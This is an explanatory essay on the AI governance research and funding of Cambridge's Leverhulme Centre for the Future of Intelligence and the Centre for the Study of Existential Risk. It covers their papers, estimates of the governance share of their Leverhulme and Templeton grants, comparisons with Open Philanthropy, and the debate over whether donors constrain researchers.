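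Three of CFI's project leaders, Anna Alexandrova, David Runciman and Stephen John, finished in March 2020, which suggests that several of the first projects ended around then. The later programme with Bonn, Desirable Digitalization, began while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The programme's *Rethinking AI for Just and Sustainable Futures* cites the Act's requirement to assess AI systems as part of the research's background.

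### The misuse of AI

In February 2017 specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), published a year later, predicts what such attacks will look like and suggests ways to prevent them. Four of its 26 authors worked at the Cambridge centres, seven at FHI and three at OpenAI.

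The report's central argument is that AI could lower the cost of attacks. In a spear-phishing attack, for example, a criminal sends a message written to deceive one particular person. Without AI, an attacker has to choose between sending a few well-researched messages and sending many crude ones. If AI can do the research and the writing, the attacker can send many well-researched messages. More people could then carry out such attacks, more often and against more targets.

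Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks that would be impractical without AI, such as one by a swarm of thousands of tiny drones. They expected other attacks to exploit weaknesses in the defenders' own AI, for instance by corrupting its training data. In politics, they worried about surveillance, targeted propaganda and manipulated video, especially in authoritarian states.

The report asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and those researchers to consider how others might misuse their results. It also encouraged AI researchers to borrow methods from computer security and bring more kinds of experts into the discussion. Its ideas about openness went further against the habits of the field, where researchers normally published their work freely. It suggested looking into risk assessments before publication in some technical areas and licences for access to some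 systems. It offered these as questions for research and acknowledged that its co-authors still disagreed about many things.

The report deliberately covered only technologies that were available or plausible within five years, and left out accidents and races between developers. Long-term AI appears mainly in the conclusion, which warns that someone with little expertise might one day give a highly capable system new and dangerous goals. Most of the report would therefore have been useful to a reader with no interest in superintelligence, although many of its authors worked at centres for long-term research.

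### The language of an AI race

Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh took up one of the missing subjects that same month. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual race to develop AI from the risks of talking about one. In a race, developers might neglect safety to get ahead of rivals, and states might come into conflict. Talk of a race could have similar effects if it persuades people that their rivals won't wait. The paper also discusses how researchers should respond and looks for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

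The paper shared the best paper award at the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, according to AIES's *Best Paper Award* (2018). The other winner was a technical paper on explaining the decisions of AI systems that learn by trial and error.

One weakness of the argument is that changing the language may not change behaviour. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and China announced its ambition to lead. A government that already believes AI will decide the balance of power has reasons to hurry, whatever language people use. The argument is stronger when rivals misread each other's intentions, because the language can then create a competition that neither side wanted.

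Kerry McInerney of CFI later argued in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China had grown over the previous five years despite earlier warnings against it. McInerney also objected that much of this talk draws on racial stereotypes about China, a point earlier critics had mostly neglected.

In June 2026 another Cambridge body, the Bennett School of Public Policy, published an anthology on the limits of the arms race metaphor. It included essays by people in diplomacy, national security, philanthropy and economics, and Harding, Turobov and Coyle (2026) were among the contributors. Eight years after the original paper, researchers evidently still thought the argument needed making, and people outside AI research were now making it too.

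### Present and future concerns

In a two-page commentary, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it was a mistake to treat immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms as unconnected to less certain dangers such as AI with superhuman abilities. By the late 2010s, people who worried about AI seemed to belong to two camps, each working on one of these sets of problems.

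They argue in their abstract that people concerned about the long term should care about present policy, because today's research directions, policies and partnerships could affect what happens much later. A body that inspects medical AI today, for instance, might one day have to inspect far more powerful systems. Their abstract also suggests that people working on immediate problems could use the long-term camp's forecasts and contingency planning.

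Other researchers then tried to make the distinction more precise. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of CFI, observes that "long-term" had acquired more than one meaning. It originally referred to problems that would arise far in the future, mainly from superintelligence, but people had also begun to use it for problems with lasting consequences, such as AI's effects on international security and the distribution of power. Problems of the second kind could begin soon.

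In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a way for the camps to cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a decision but not on the reasons for it. For example, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about human extinction might both support independent audits of AI systems. Matthijs Maas worked at CSER.

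This is a sensible basis for joint projects, but it works only where the two groups want the same thing. It doesn't help a centre with money for one new researcher decide whether to hire someone to study biased algorithms or loss of control. The idea suited CFI particularly well because its remit already covered both.

### From principles to evidence

In the late 2010s many groups published ethical principles for AI. Most held that AI should serve the common good, not harm people, and respect values such as fairness, privacy and autonomy. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) argued that this agreement was only a starting point, because the principles conflict when people try to apply them. For example, a hospital might need its patients' private records to make a diagnostic system more accurate, and a commitment to both privacy and health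 doesn't settle whether it should use them.

The paper therefore called for researchers to focus on these tensions and how to resolve them in particular cases. The same four people, with Kanta Dihal, used the idea again in *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), a research roadmap that the Nuffield Foundation commissioned.

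*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) cites the paper on principles but addresses a different problem, which is that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its principles, even if they are good. The report draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on a system of technology, laws and institutions rather than a manufacturer's publicity about safety.

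The project grew out of a workshop in April 2019. The report has 59 authors, but some contributed only ideas or reviews and may not agree with all of it. Two of its five lead authors, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, held posts at both CFI and CSER, and two others worked at OpenAI. It was unusual for a company to help design checks on its own claims. OpenAI's involvement provided inside knowledge of what was practical, but it also gave the company some influence over the report's recommendations to companies.

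The authors wanted AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that people can test with evidence and argument. Their ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware:

- **Institutions:** A task force should study how to organise and pay for independent audits. Developers should test their systems by simulating attacks on them, pay outsiders who find bias or safety flaws, and share information about accidents and failures.
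- **Software:** Standards bodies should help to develop requirements for records of how safety-critical systems were built and used. Developers and funders should support research on understanding how AI systems reach their results, and developers should share tools for protecting private data.
- **Hardware:** Industry and academia should work on secure chips, an AI laboratory should measure in detail the computing power one project uses, and governments should buy more computing power for academics.

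The recommendation on measuring computing power shows how a technical record could support governance. If a company tells an auditor how much computing power it used for a project, and the auditor finds that it had much more available, the difference might point to unreported work. This would require a common way of measuring use, which companies didn't have in 2020, so the report proposed a trial rather than a general requirement to report everything.

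A university researcher can't reproduce a company's result without enough computers to run the same experiment. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that governments pay for them, since academics have no financial interest in whether the company is right.

The report acknowledges the limits of its approach. A narrow claim, such as a score on one safety test, is easier to check than the claim people care about, that a system is safe. People may not check a claim even when they could, and those who find it false may have no power to act. The report concludes that regulation would still be necessary. AI companies now commonly run simulated attacks on their own systems, but many people in computer security had recommended the practice, so it is hard to know how much this report contributed.

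### Cooperation between China and the West

In July 2019 the Cambridge researchers held a workshop on trust between cultures, with participants from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions. Some participants knew of meetings about Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) drew on the workshop discussions to examine what prevented cooperation between East Asia and the West. Three of its five authors were at Cambridge and two were in Beijing.

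They argued that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust than people usually suppose, and that deep disagreement about values causes less. One of their examples is the translation of China's 2017 AI plan. In the original, China was to become "a primary AI innovation center" by 2030, but some English versions changed this to the world's primary centre. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the AI industries. The researchers accepted that the change in wording was small, but thought it turned an ambition to be among the leaders into a plan for dominance.

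They acknowledged real differences but argued that countries could still cooperate, because AI doesn't need the same rules everywhere and people can sometimes agree on a practical measure while disagreeing about the values behind it. Health care might need regional standards, while military AI is more likely to need international ones, since automated systems could escalate a conflict faster than people could step in.

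This fits well with the paper on principles, which Whittlestone also helped to write, since both papers focus on specific decisions. She and her colleagues warned in that paper that people who agree on general values may still disagree about a case, and the hope here is that people with different values may still agree about one.

The practical recommendations were for universities: joint research, translations of important documents, exchange programmes for young researchers, and conferences that move between continents. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought academics were well placed for this because they can work together even when each strongly criticises the other's government. They acknowledged that academics don't control the governments and companies that matter most, and called for more research on political tensions and unequal power. They also argued that cooperation could matter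 far more if AI became transformative, and that the necessary agreements might take decades to build.

The project led to further work. The paper also came out in Chinese, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-author Yi Zeng started a series of translations, according to CSER. *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023) describes a series of meetings that CFI supported between 2019 and 2022. The third included speakers from Brazil, Malaysia, Russia and South Africa, so the discussion had spread well beyond the regions in the original paper. Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, called the paper "fairly remarkable" but said it had received surprisingly little attention beyond academia.

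### Advice to governments

Ó hÉigeartaigh leads AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of CFI and CSER. Its researchers study which AI developments could have extreme or long-lasting effects, what people could do now to improve those effects, and how to get the resulting policies adopted. According to the Trust & Technology Initiative's *AI: Futures and Responsibility*, the programme has made recommendations to UK, EU and UN bodies on AI ethics, safety and long-term impacts.

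The AI: Futures and Responsibility programme explains on its site that it looks for measures that would help in many possible futures, because nobody knows how AI will develop. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* offers good examples, such as independent audits, which would be useful if AI progress slowed down and more useful if it sped up.

CSER also gave its own advice, including a presentation to the House of Lords in 2017. Belfield later prepared written evidence with Nick Bostrom and Sam Hilton on a proposed British version of ARPA, the American agency that funds risky defence research. The evidence was about how to set up a research funder, so it was more science policy than AI governance.

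These activities show that the centres had access to policymakers, but they are much weaker evidence of influence, since a government can ignore a recommendation or adopt a measure that several other groups had also suggested. CFI has also employed at least one specialist in the field, Martina Kunz. An undated list of CFI members from CSaP, Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, gives her position as research associate in international AI governance.

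### Who paid for the research

The Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for much of the two centres, but neither is named in the funding statements for the works in the table.

| Work | Funder named | Type of funder |
|---|---|---|
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) | Future of Life Institute, for part of the work | Field-aligned |
| *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) | Not established | Not established |
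| *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) | None in Cambridge's repository record | Not established |
| *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019) | Not established | Not established |
| The Nuffield research roadmap (2019) | Nuffield Foundation | Conventional |
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) | None; the acknowledgements thank individuals and workshop participants | Not established |
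| *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation* (2020) | February Foundation and Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Unclear |

The funders in the last entry are easy to miss because the acknowledgements in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* thank only people. The two foundations appear in Cambridge's repository record for the paper, which also shows that the Silicon Valley money came through the University of Oxford. Community foundations often pass on money for other donors, so the original source may have been someone else. It could have been the Future of Life Institute, which had supported FHI's researchers in Oxford since 2015, but the record doesn't show this.

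Leverhulme may have helped fund a paper that doesn't acknowledge it. The Trust's core grant to CFI probably went mainly on research staff, so it very likely paid for some of the authors' time. The authors may also have seen little need to thank the Trust separately, because the affiliation "Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence" already names it at the top of the paper.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is the work most likely to have had support from both kinds of funder. The acknowledgement lists only the Future of Life Institute, but CSER had hired SJ Beard, one of the report's 26 authors, with Templeton money. If Beard still held that post, Templeton was paying Beard while the institute supported the project. Ó hÉigeartaigh had posts at both Cambridge centres, so Leverhulme money may have contributed as well.

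Templeton's support is much clearer for general research on extreme risks at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER says on the project's page that a Templeton grant made the work possible. The page links to about 30 papers, talks and other items, none of which appears to be about AI governance. They range from supervolcanoes and chemical weapons to methods for combining experts' judgements, and include the evidence on a British ARPA. But CSER lists them as "related resources", and some are by people at other institutions, so Templeton may not have paid for all of them.

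It is unclear who funded the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme, as neither its own site nor the Trust & Technology Initiative names a funder. Leverhulme's core grant could have covered part of it, since CFI is one of the two hosts, though John Burden's research post had a separate grant. The programme also aims to get policies adopted, which is close to the advocacy and short-term policy research that the Leverhulme Trust does not fund. It therefore seems likely that the programme had more than one funder, with Leverhulme better suited to the research and other donors to the policy work.

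## How much of the money went to AI governance?

Probably about a third of the money went to AI governance. The Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation together gave CFI and CSER about $19.6 million, and under mid-range assumptions about $6.4 million of that paid for AI governance research. The estimate depends on how one divides up the centres' work, and counting only the projects named after policy or regulation gives about $3.3 million.

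### An early count of the field's spending

Sebastian Farquhar's 2017 survey of AI safety budgets, which AI Impacts republished, covered organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. If only part of an organisation's work fitted, he estimated the share from its projects. He left out near-term AI policy. He also left out mainstream computer science that might prove useful for safety, because its relevance was hard to judge.

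Farquhar tried to record money in the year people spent it, not the year a funder announced it. For example, the Future of Life Institute awarded its first grants in 2015, but he assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. His 2015 total also includes none of the Leverhulme award for CFI, which was worth about $15 million when Cambridge announced it that December, more than four times what the whole field spent that year.

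The table gives his totals and adds up his separate lines for AI strategy, the category closest to governance.

| Year | All AI safety | AI strategy | Strategy as a share | CFI's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | $0.80 million | 46% | None |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $0.93 million | 28% | None |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $1.50 million | 23% | $0.05 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | $2.14 million | 20% | $0.50 million |

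Spending on strategy grew, but spending on technical research grew faster. FHI accounted for at least four-fifths of strategy spending every year, counting a strategy centre it ran with money received through the Future of Life Institute.

These numbers are rough, as Farquhar said. He called the 2017 forecasts "a very loose guess" and had not asked the centres how fast they could hire. For AI companies, he estimated the number of safety researchers and assumed that each cost $300,000 a year, so a researcher who left a poorly paid non-profit job for OpenAI could appear to cost about ten times as much while doing the same work. He also thought he might have missed some organisations, and might have counted some money twice where one funder passed it to another.

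Farquhar's summary also does not quite match his individual budget lines, though the differences do not change the general picture. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, but his lines give about 60 per cent. His lines for 2017 add up to $10.1 million, not $10.5 million.

### Where the Cambridge money appears

Farquhar listed CFI on a single line, "Value alignment and policy implications", under AI ethics. The two amounts on that line must be for 2016 and 2017, because the other lines for 2014 and 2015 add up exactly to his totals for those years.

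Farquhar's forecast of $0.5 million for CFI in 2017 is a third of what Leverhulme had agreed to pay each year. He forecast the same amount for CHAI, which worked only on AI safety, and for Carnegie Mellon's ethics endowment, about which he had few details. The figure therefore looks like a standard guess for a new centre, and it can't be read as his estimate of how much of CFI's work concerned AI safety. He warned that slow hiring would hold down spending at CFI and CHAI, and CFI's research posts were not due to begin until April 2017.

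Farquhar does not list CSER. He listed a small AI programme at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, so he did not exclude centres that studied many kinds of catastrophe. He may have overlooked CSER, or decided that its Templeton project was not about AI. The only other Cambridge entries are two Future of Life Institute grants for technical research, together worth about $30,000 in 2016.

None of the Leverhulme or Templeton money at Cambridge therefore counts as strategy in the survey, but some conventional money does, through FHI at Oxford. When Open Philanthropy (2017) assessed FHI for a grant, it named the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust among FHI's funders and said that most of FHI's income came from academic grants. FHI's whole budget was then about £1 million a year, roughly what CFI was to receive annually from Leverhulme alone.

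### A high, a low and a middle estimate

Farquhar's survey ends too early to show what the Cambridge grants paid for, so an estimate has to start from the amounts awarded. Leverhulme's £10 million comes to $15 million at the CFI announcement's rate of $1.50 to the pound. Templeton gave CSER $4.35 million in two grants and gave CFI $0.23 million to study AI narratives.

| Estimate | Leverhulme to CFI | Templeton to CSER | Templeton to CFI | Total for governance |
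|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | All: $15 million | All: $4.35 million | All: $0.23 million | $19.6 million |
| Middle | 3.5 of 9 projects: $5.8 million | One-eighth: $0.5 million | None | $6.4 million |
| Low | 2 of 9 projects: $3.3 million | None | None | $3.3 million |

The high figure is an upper limit, too high to use as an estimate because it counts research on animal minds and supervolcanoes as AI governance. It is useful for comparisons, because if another funder gave more than this for governance, that funder ranks higher however the Cambridge projects are classified.

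The low figure includes only the two CFI projects with policy or regulation in their names, on responsible innovation and autonomous weapons. It is based on the assumption that CFI's nine completed projects each took an equal share of the whole ten-year grant. It includes no money for CSER because none of CSER's Templeton posts was specifically for AI policy.

The middle figure includes all of CFI's project on politics and democracy and half of its horizon-scanning project. It also includes an eighth of the Templeton money for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which paid for research on extreme risks in general. AI is one of CSER's four areas of work, alongside biological risks, environmental risks and the management of extreme risks as a whole, so a quarter of the money is assigned to AI and half of that quarter to governance. This may be generous, because few of the Templeton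 posts had much to do with AI.

The assumption of equal shares is the weakest part of the calculation. Projects with one postdoctoral researcher and projects with three would have cost very different amounts, and CFI's early projects may be a poor guide to its spending in its last five years. The only part of the award whose size is known is roughly consistent with equal shares. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which worked mainly on value alignment, was to receive about $1.5 million, and an equal share is about $1.7 million.

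Changing one assumption at a time moves the middle figure as follows.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Leave out horizon-scanning | $5.5 million |
| Count horizon-scanning in full | $7.2 million |
| Leave out autonomous weapons as a near-term subject | $4.7 million |
| Assume governance took half of CFI's money in its last five years | $7.2 million |
| Assume none of CSER's Templeton money went to AI governance | $5.8 million |
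| Count all of CSER's AI quarter as governance | $6.9 million |
| Use the exchange rate of March 2017, about $1.23 to the pound | $5.3 million |

Assumptions about CSER hardly affect the estimate, because Leverhulme provided three-quarters of the money. It depends much more on which of CFI's nine projects count as AI governance. Each project is worth a quarter of the middle estimate, so two reasonable people who disagree about whether to count the work on weapons and democracy could produce estimates that differ by $3 million.

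The pound fell after the award, and Leverhulme paid in pounds over many years, so $15 million overstates what CFI received in dollars. At the 2017 exchange rate, even the low estimate drops to $2.7 million, so that estimate is cautious but not a true minimum.

These figures leave out the other conventional funders. The European Research Council's €2 million grant to FHI produced 14 listed publications, of which three are plainly about AI governance. Dividing the grant equally among the publications would assign about €430,000 to governance and raise the middle total by less than a tenth. Counting papers is even cruder than counting projects, since a long report and a short article get the same weight.

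### Compared with Open Philanthropy's grants

*Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly to support AI governance. Open Philanthropy guessed that 22 of them were more than 90 per cent for governance, four were between 35 and 90 per cent, and 11 were less than 35 per cent. It chose those cut-offs for convenience and did not use the guesses in its budgets.

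Its definition is also wider than the one behind the Cambridge estimates. Besides research, it includes "practice and influence", meaning efforts to get companies and governments to adopt good ideas. The Leverhulme Trust would not have paid for some of that work. Comparing the two therefore makes Open Philanthropy's research spending look somewhat larger than it was.

The grants also ran for different periods, so annual rates are a fairer comparison than totals. The middle estimate works out to about $0.58 million a year for CFI over ten years, and about $0.09 million a year for CSER over the six years for which Templeton awarded money.

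| Funder and recipient | Period | Governance money per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme and Templeton to Cambridge, low | While both were paying | $0.33 million |
| Leverhulme and Templeton to Cambridge, middle | While both were paying | $0.67 million |
| Leverhulme and Templeton to Cambridge, high | While both were paying | $2.3 million |
| Open Philanthropy to FHI | Three years from 2018 | At most $1.4 million |
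| Open Philanthropy to the Centre for the Governance of AI | Two years from December 2021 | $1.3 million |
| Open Philanthropy to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, first grant | Five years from 2019 | At least $9.9 million |

The FHI figure is lower than its famous donation suggests. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) reported a gift of "up to" £13.3 million. Only £6 million was firmly committed at the start, and the rest depended on hiring. Open Philanthropy still lists a maximum of £13.4 million, but it had committed only $12.25 million by its last update in January 2021, and the table uses that smaller sum. The money also paid for biosecurity, technical AI safety and a training programme, and Open Philanthropy guessed that less than 35 per cent went to governance.

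The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of Allan Dafoe's programme at FHI. Open Philanthropy gave it $450,000 in 2020 and then $2.5 million over two years, about twice the Cambridge rate in the middle case. According to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building*, the $2.5 million was for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field. The Cambridge centres received less governance money than these two Oxford groups, but the amount was not trivial.

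The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received far more for governance than Cambridge did, however the Cambridge projects are classified. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million in January 2019 to set up CSET as a think tank on technology and national security, with AI as its first subject. Even if only 90 per cent of that counts as governance funding, CSET received about 15 times as much per year as Cambridge did in the middle case, and more than four times as much as in the high case.

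CSET also had a different job from CFI, whose policy researchers were academics with a decade to develop a field. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, CSET was to write briefings for policymakers and train people for policy jobs. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents and arms races, and wanted them to get better advice. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation.

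Open Philanthropy made two more grants in 2021, the first of $8 million and the second of $38.9 million over three years, bringing the total to about $102 million. CSET expected the money to last through 2025, which works out at roughly $15 million a year from 2019.

Before CSET existed, the balance was much closer. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to FHI was worth $2 million, so at most $0.7 million of it was for governance, about one year of the middle Cambridge figure. Open Philanthropy also made several smaller governance grants that year, including one for Dafoe at Yale. It gave OpenAI $30 million and guessed that 35 to 90 per cent of that supported governance, or at least $10.5 million. But OpenAI was an AI developer, so the grant shows little about how much money university researchers had. Among academic centres in 2017 and 2018, the Leverhulme award was one of the larger sources of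 money for AI governance, even if governance received only a third of it.

### Governance funding after 2017

Farquhar had forecast $10.5 million for the whole field in 2017. By 2023 Open Philanthropy alone was spending about $46 million a year on AI safety of all kinds, and governments had begun to fund it too. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a database of events and grants up to June 2026, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The database attributes $159 million of its recorded grants to Britain's AI Security Institute.

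In the same database, annual funding for AI governance rises from $0.4 million in 2018 to $3.6 million in 2021 and $18.4 million in 2023. Funding surely grew, but these amounts are too low for at least some years. Open Philanthropy's two grants to CSET in 2021 came to nearly $47 million, 13 times the database's entire governance figure for that year. The apparent 46-fold increase since 2018 therefore partly reflects which grants the database includes.

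Total giving has since grown considerably. The amounts in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide for applicants and donors, add up to about $566 million for 2025, including $409 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, but this includes some double counting and $1 billion from Coefficient Giving for catastrophic risks in general, not only those from AI.

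Manifund does not separate funding for governance from funding for technical safety, but its descriptions of the funders show that governance is no longer a side interest. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that may give up to $100 million across all its causes in 2026, names only one AI programme on its site, AI governance. The Astralis Foundation, which planned to reach about the same sum, concentrates on safety and governance in Europe and on international cooperation in Asia. Jaan Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund now include liability laws, certification of data centres and speed limits on AI development.

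Individual grants show the change more clearly. GovAI received at least $6.2 million in 2025, counting the two February grants listed by Open Philanthropy and the one in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million in a single gift to the RAND Corporation, the American policy research institute that Matheny now runs, and he used it for RAND's centre on technology and security policy. Each sum is close to the middle estimate of Leverhulme and Templeton's total spending on AI governance at Cambridge.

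Some conventional foundations have also funded this work, but with much smaller amounts. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce the risks. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $275,000 given to CSET in October 2024 for a year's general support. That was about 2 per cent of what CSET had been receiving annually from Open Philanthropy.

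## Did conventional funding leave researchers freer, and did it last?

Conventional funding let the Cambridge centres study subjects that the field's usual donors would probably not have paid for. It freed researchers from those donors only for a time, because the grants had end dates and the centres then needed other funding. CSER has continued for four years since its Templeton money ended, partly with help from a field-aligned funder. CFI's ten-year Leverhulme grant is only now ending.

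### The case against relying on a few donors

The best-known complaint about the field's donors came from two of its own researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that one outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach, had dominated the study of existential risk from the start. This approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond the present human body and mind. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, regardless of who enjoys it or when. Strong longtermists hold that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever is likely to be best for the very distant future.

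Cremer and Kemp thought that few people accept all three beliefs, and that the combination distorts research. For example, researchers often rank AI above climate change because they can more easily tell a complete story in which AI kills everyone, even though they have far more data about the climate. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to recruit people with different values and backgrounds, and wanted assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on its policy recommendations.

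They wrote little about money in the main text, but in a footnote they listed Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin and Open Philanthropy as sources of the field's funds. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risks by December 2021, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks. AI received nearly three-fifths of the combined total. The list, which they said was not comprehensive, does not include the Leverhulme Trust or the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

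When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that it had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, had told them privately that researchers who criticised the movement's central figures could lose funding from effective altruist sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some had tried to stop publication, largely for that reason. Cremer said she did not know whether the fear was justified, but argued that a field where people have that fear is not free. She wanted effective altruism to break up its big funding bodies, and wanted research organisations to depend less on them and on technology billionaires.

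On this account, donors don't need to interfere, because researchers know what the donors believe, will need another grant in a few years, and so avoid offending them. If that is right, a centre whose funder has no view on AI should be a better place to disagree.

### Replies to the charge

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied within days. He said he was sorry that the two had faced such pressure and would be glad to fund or otherwise encourage detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. This is some evidence that leading figures did not want to suppress dissent. Such funding would not have removed the problem Cremer described, though, because people inside the movement would still have decided which critics to pay.

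Other readers told Cremer and Kemp that the field was already intellectually diverse and welcomed criticism, and that the techno-utopian approach either did not exist or did not dominate. The evidence is mixed. The paper came out, and Cremer and Kemp (2024) later republished it as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. In May 2023 FHI and CSER held a joint workshop on pluralism, and researchers who attended drew up the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, in which they called for a diversity of methods and perspectives and accepted that the field had not yet achieved it. FHI co-hosted the workshop even though it had by then relied heavily on Open Philanthropy for years.

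Unwritten criticism is difficult to measure. When asked for examples, later critics of effective altruism answered that there would be few, because frightened researchers do not publish. That is reasonable, but it means that a shortage of examples cannot count against the theory either. The critics could offer testimony from people who said they had kept quiet for fear of losing money or access.

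A simpler defence is that donors may support whatever they think matters most. Open Philanthropy put more into AI than into other catastrophic risks because it had made AI a priority. Cremer and Kemp's objection is stronger against the whole field than against any one donor, because a foundation with firm views can shape a subject that has only three funders, though it would do little harm to one with twenty.

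Their argument for diversity also does not by itself support conventional funding. They cite research by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group of individually better ones. That finding is about researchers, so having more funders would help only if they chose different people or let the same people do different work.

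### Freedom to choose the question

Kemp's position shows that conventional money helped a great deal but gave little protection. CSER had recruited him for the horizon-scanning work that Templeton's first grant set up. When *Democratising Risk* appeared, Templeton's second grant was already paying CSER to study how global risks affect one another. Cremer and Kemp recommended very similar research, on how failures spread and what makes societies vulnerable, instead of going through a list of separate hazards.

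The researchers still worried that funders in effective altruism might turn against their institutions. The worry was reasonable at CSER, where the Templeton grant had less than a year to run and several other supporters were aligned with the field. A fixed-term grant protects researchers from other donors while it lasts, but the protection weakens as the end approaches and they start to think about who will fund them next.

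CFI had funding for much longer. For most of its ten years, it could stay open without satisfying a donor with views on AI risk. This security mainly benefited the centre, since postdoctoral researchers on contracts of a few years still had to find their next jobs.

The range of work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is the best evidence that its funding widened the field. *About the project* lists history, literary studies, media studies and design among the centre's disciplines, alongside machine learning and philosophy. CFI researchers compared animal and machine minds, collected stories about AI from around the world and asked what social justice requires of AI design. Donors concerned mainly with extinction would have had little reason to fund most of this work.

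The Leverhulme Trust created the centre, and other conventional funders then paid for some of its work. Templeton supported the study of AI narratives. Stiftung Mercator gave €1.9 million for Desirable Digitalisation, part of a package of nearly €4 million shared with Bonn, according to I-Connect007's *Cambridge Awarded €1.9M to Stop AI Undermining ‘Core Human Values’*.

Researchers had less freedom over the purpose of their work. The Trust excluded advocacy and short-term policy research, so they could choose AI regulation as a topic but could not easily use the grant to get a regulation adopted. Open Philanthropy would fund that kind of work. Academic careers also discourage work aimed at changing policy, because appointment panels generally give more weight to articles and books than to briefings for ministers.

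The Trust's director, Anna Vignoles, said that society might wait "many more decades" for a return on such research, and that a charity could wait when other funders could not (Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment 'shows confidence' in blue-sky research* (2025)). A new academic field needs that patience, but in AI governance it can also be a disadvantage, because governments were writing rules for AI well before CFI's ten years ended.

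### Breadth or dilution?

Some people in the AI safety community thought that the Cambridge centres had produced too little for their size and standing. The disagreement became public after FHI closed in 2024. Oliver Habryka, who had assessed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, a field-aligned funder, argued that the obvious way to judge Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice on how FHI should have been run was to look at CSER and CFI, and he thought poorly of both. Another participant wrote, more gently, that FHI had been much more successful at research on humanity's future than similar organisations that were better at looking normal and respectable.

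Habryka did not set out his full case, which he said would take dozens of pages. He argued that nobody asks for such evidence when people praise an organisation, so critics should not have to supply it. Others in the discussion objected that his serious claims lacked support and that some were personal. Habryka said he had changed his mind about parts of an earlier written assessment of CSER, though he still thought it a decent starting point.

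Ó hÉigeartaigh partly sympathized with Habryka's reluctance. He doubted that a book-length critique and reply would be worth everyone's time, because the two sides differed in worldview and culture as well as on the facts. He added that professional obligations limited what he could say. He wrote that his papers and online comments were all public and that readers could form their own opinion.

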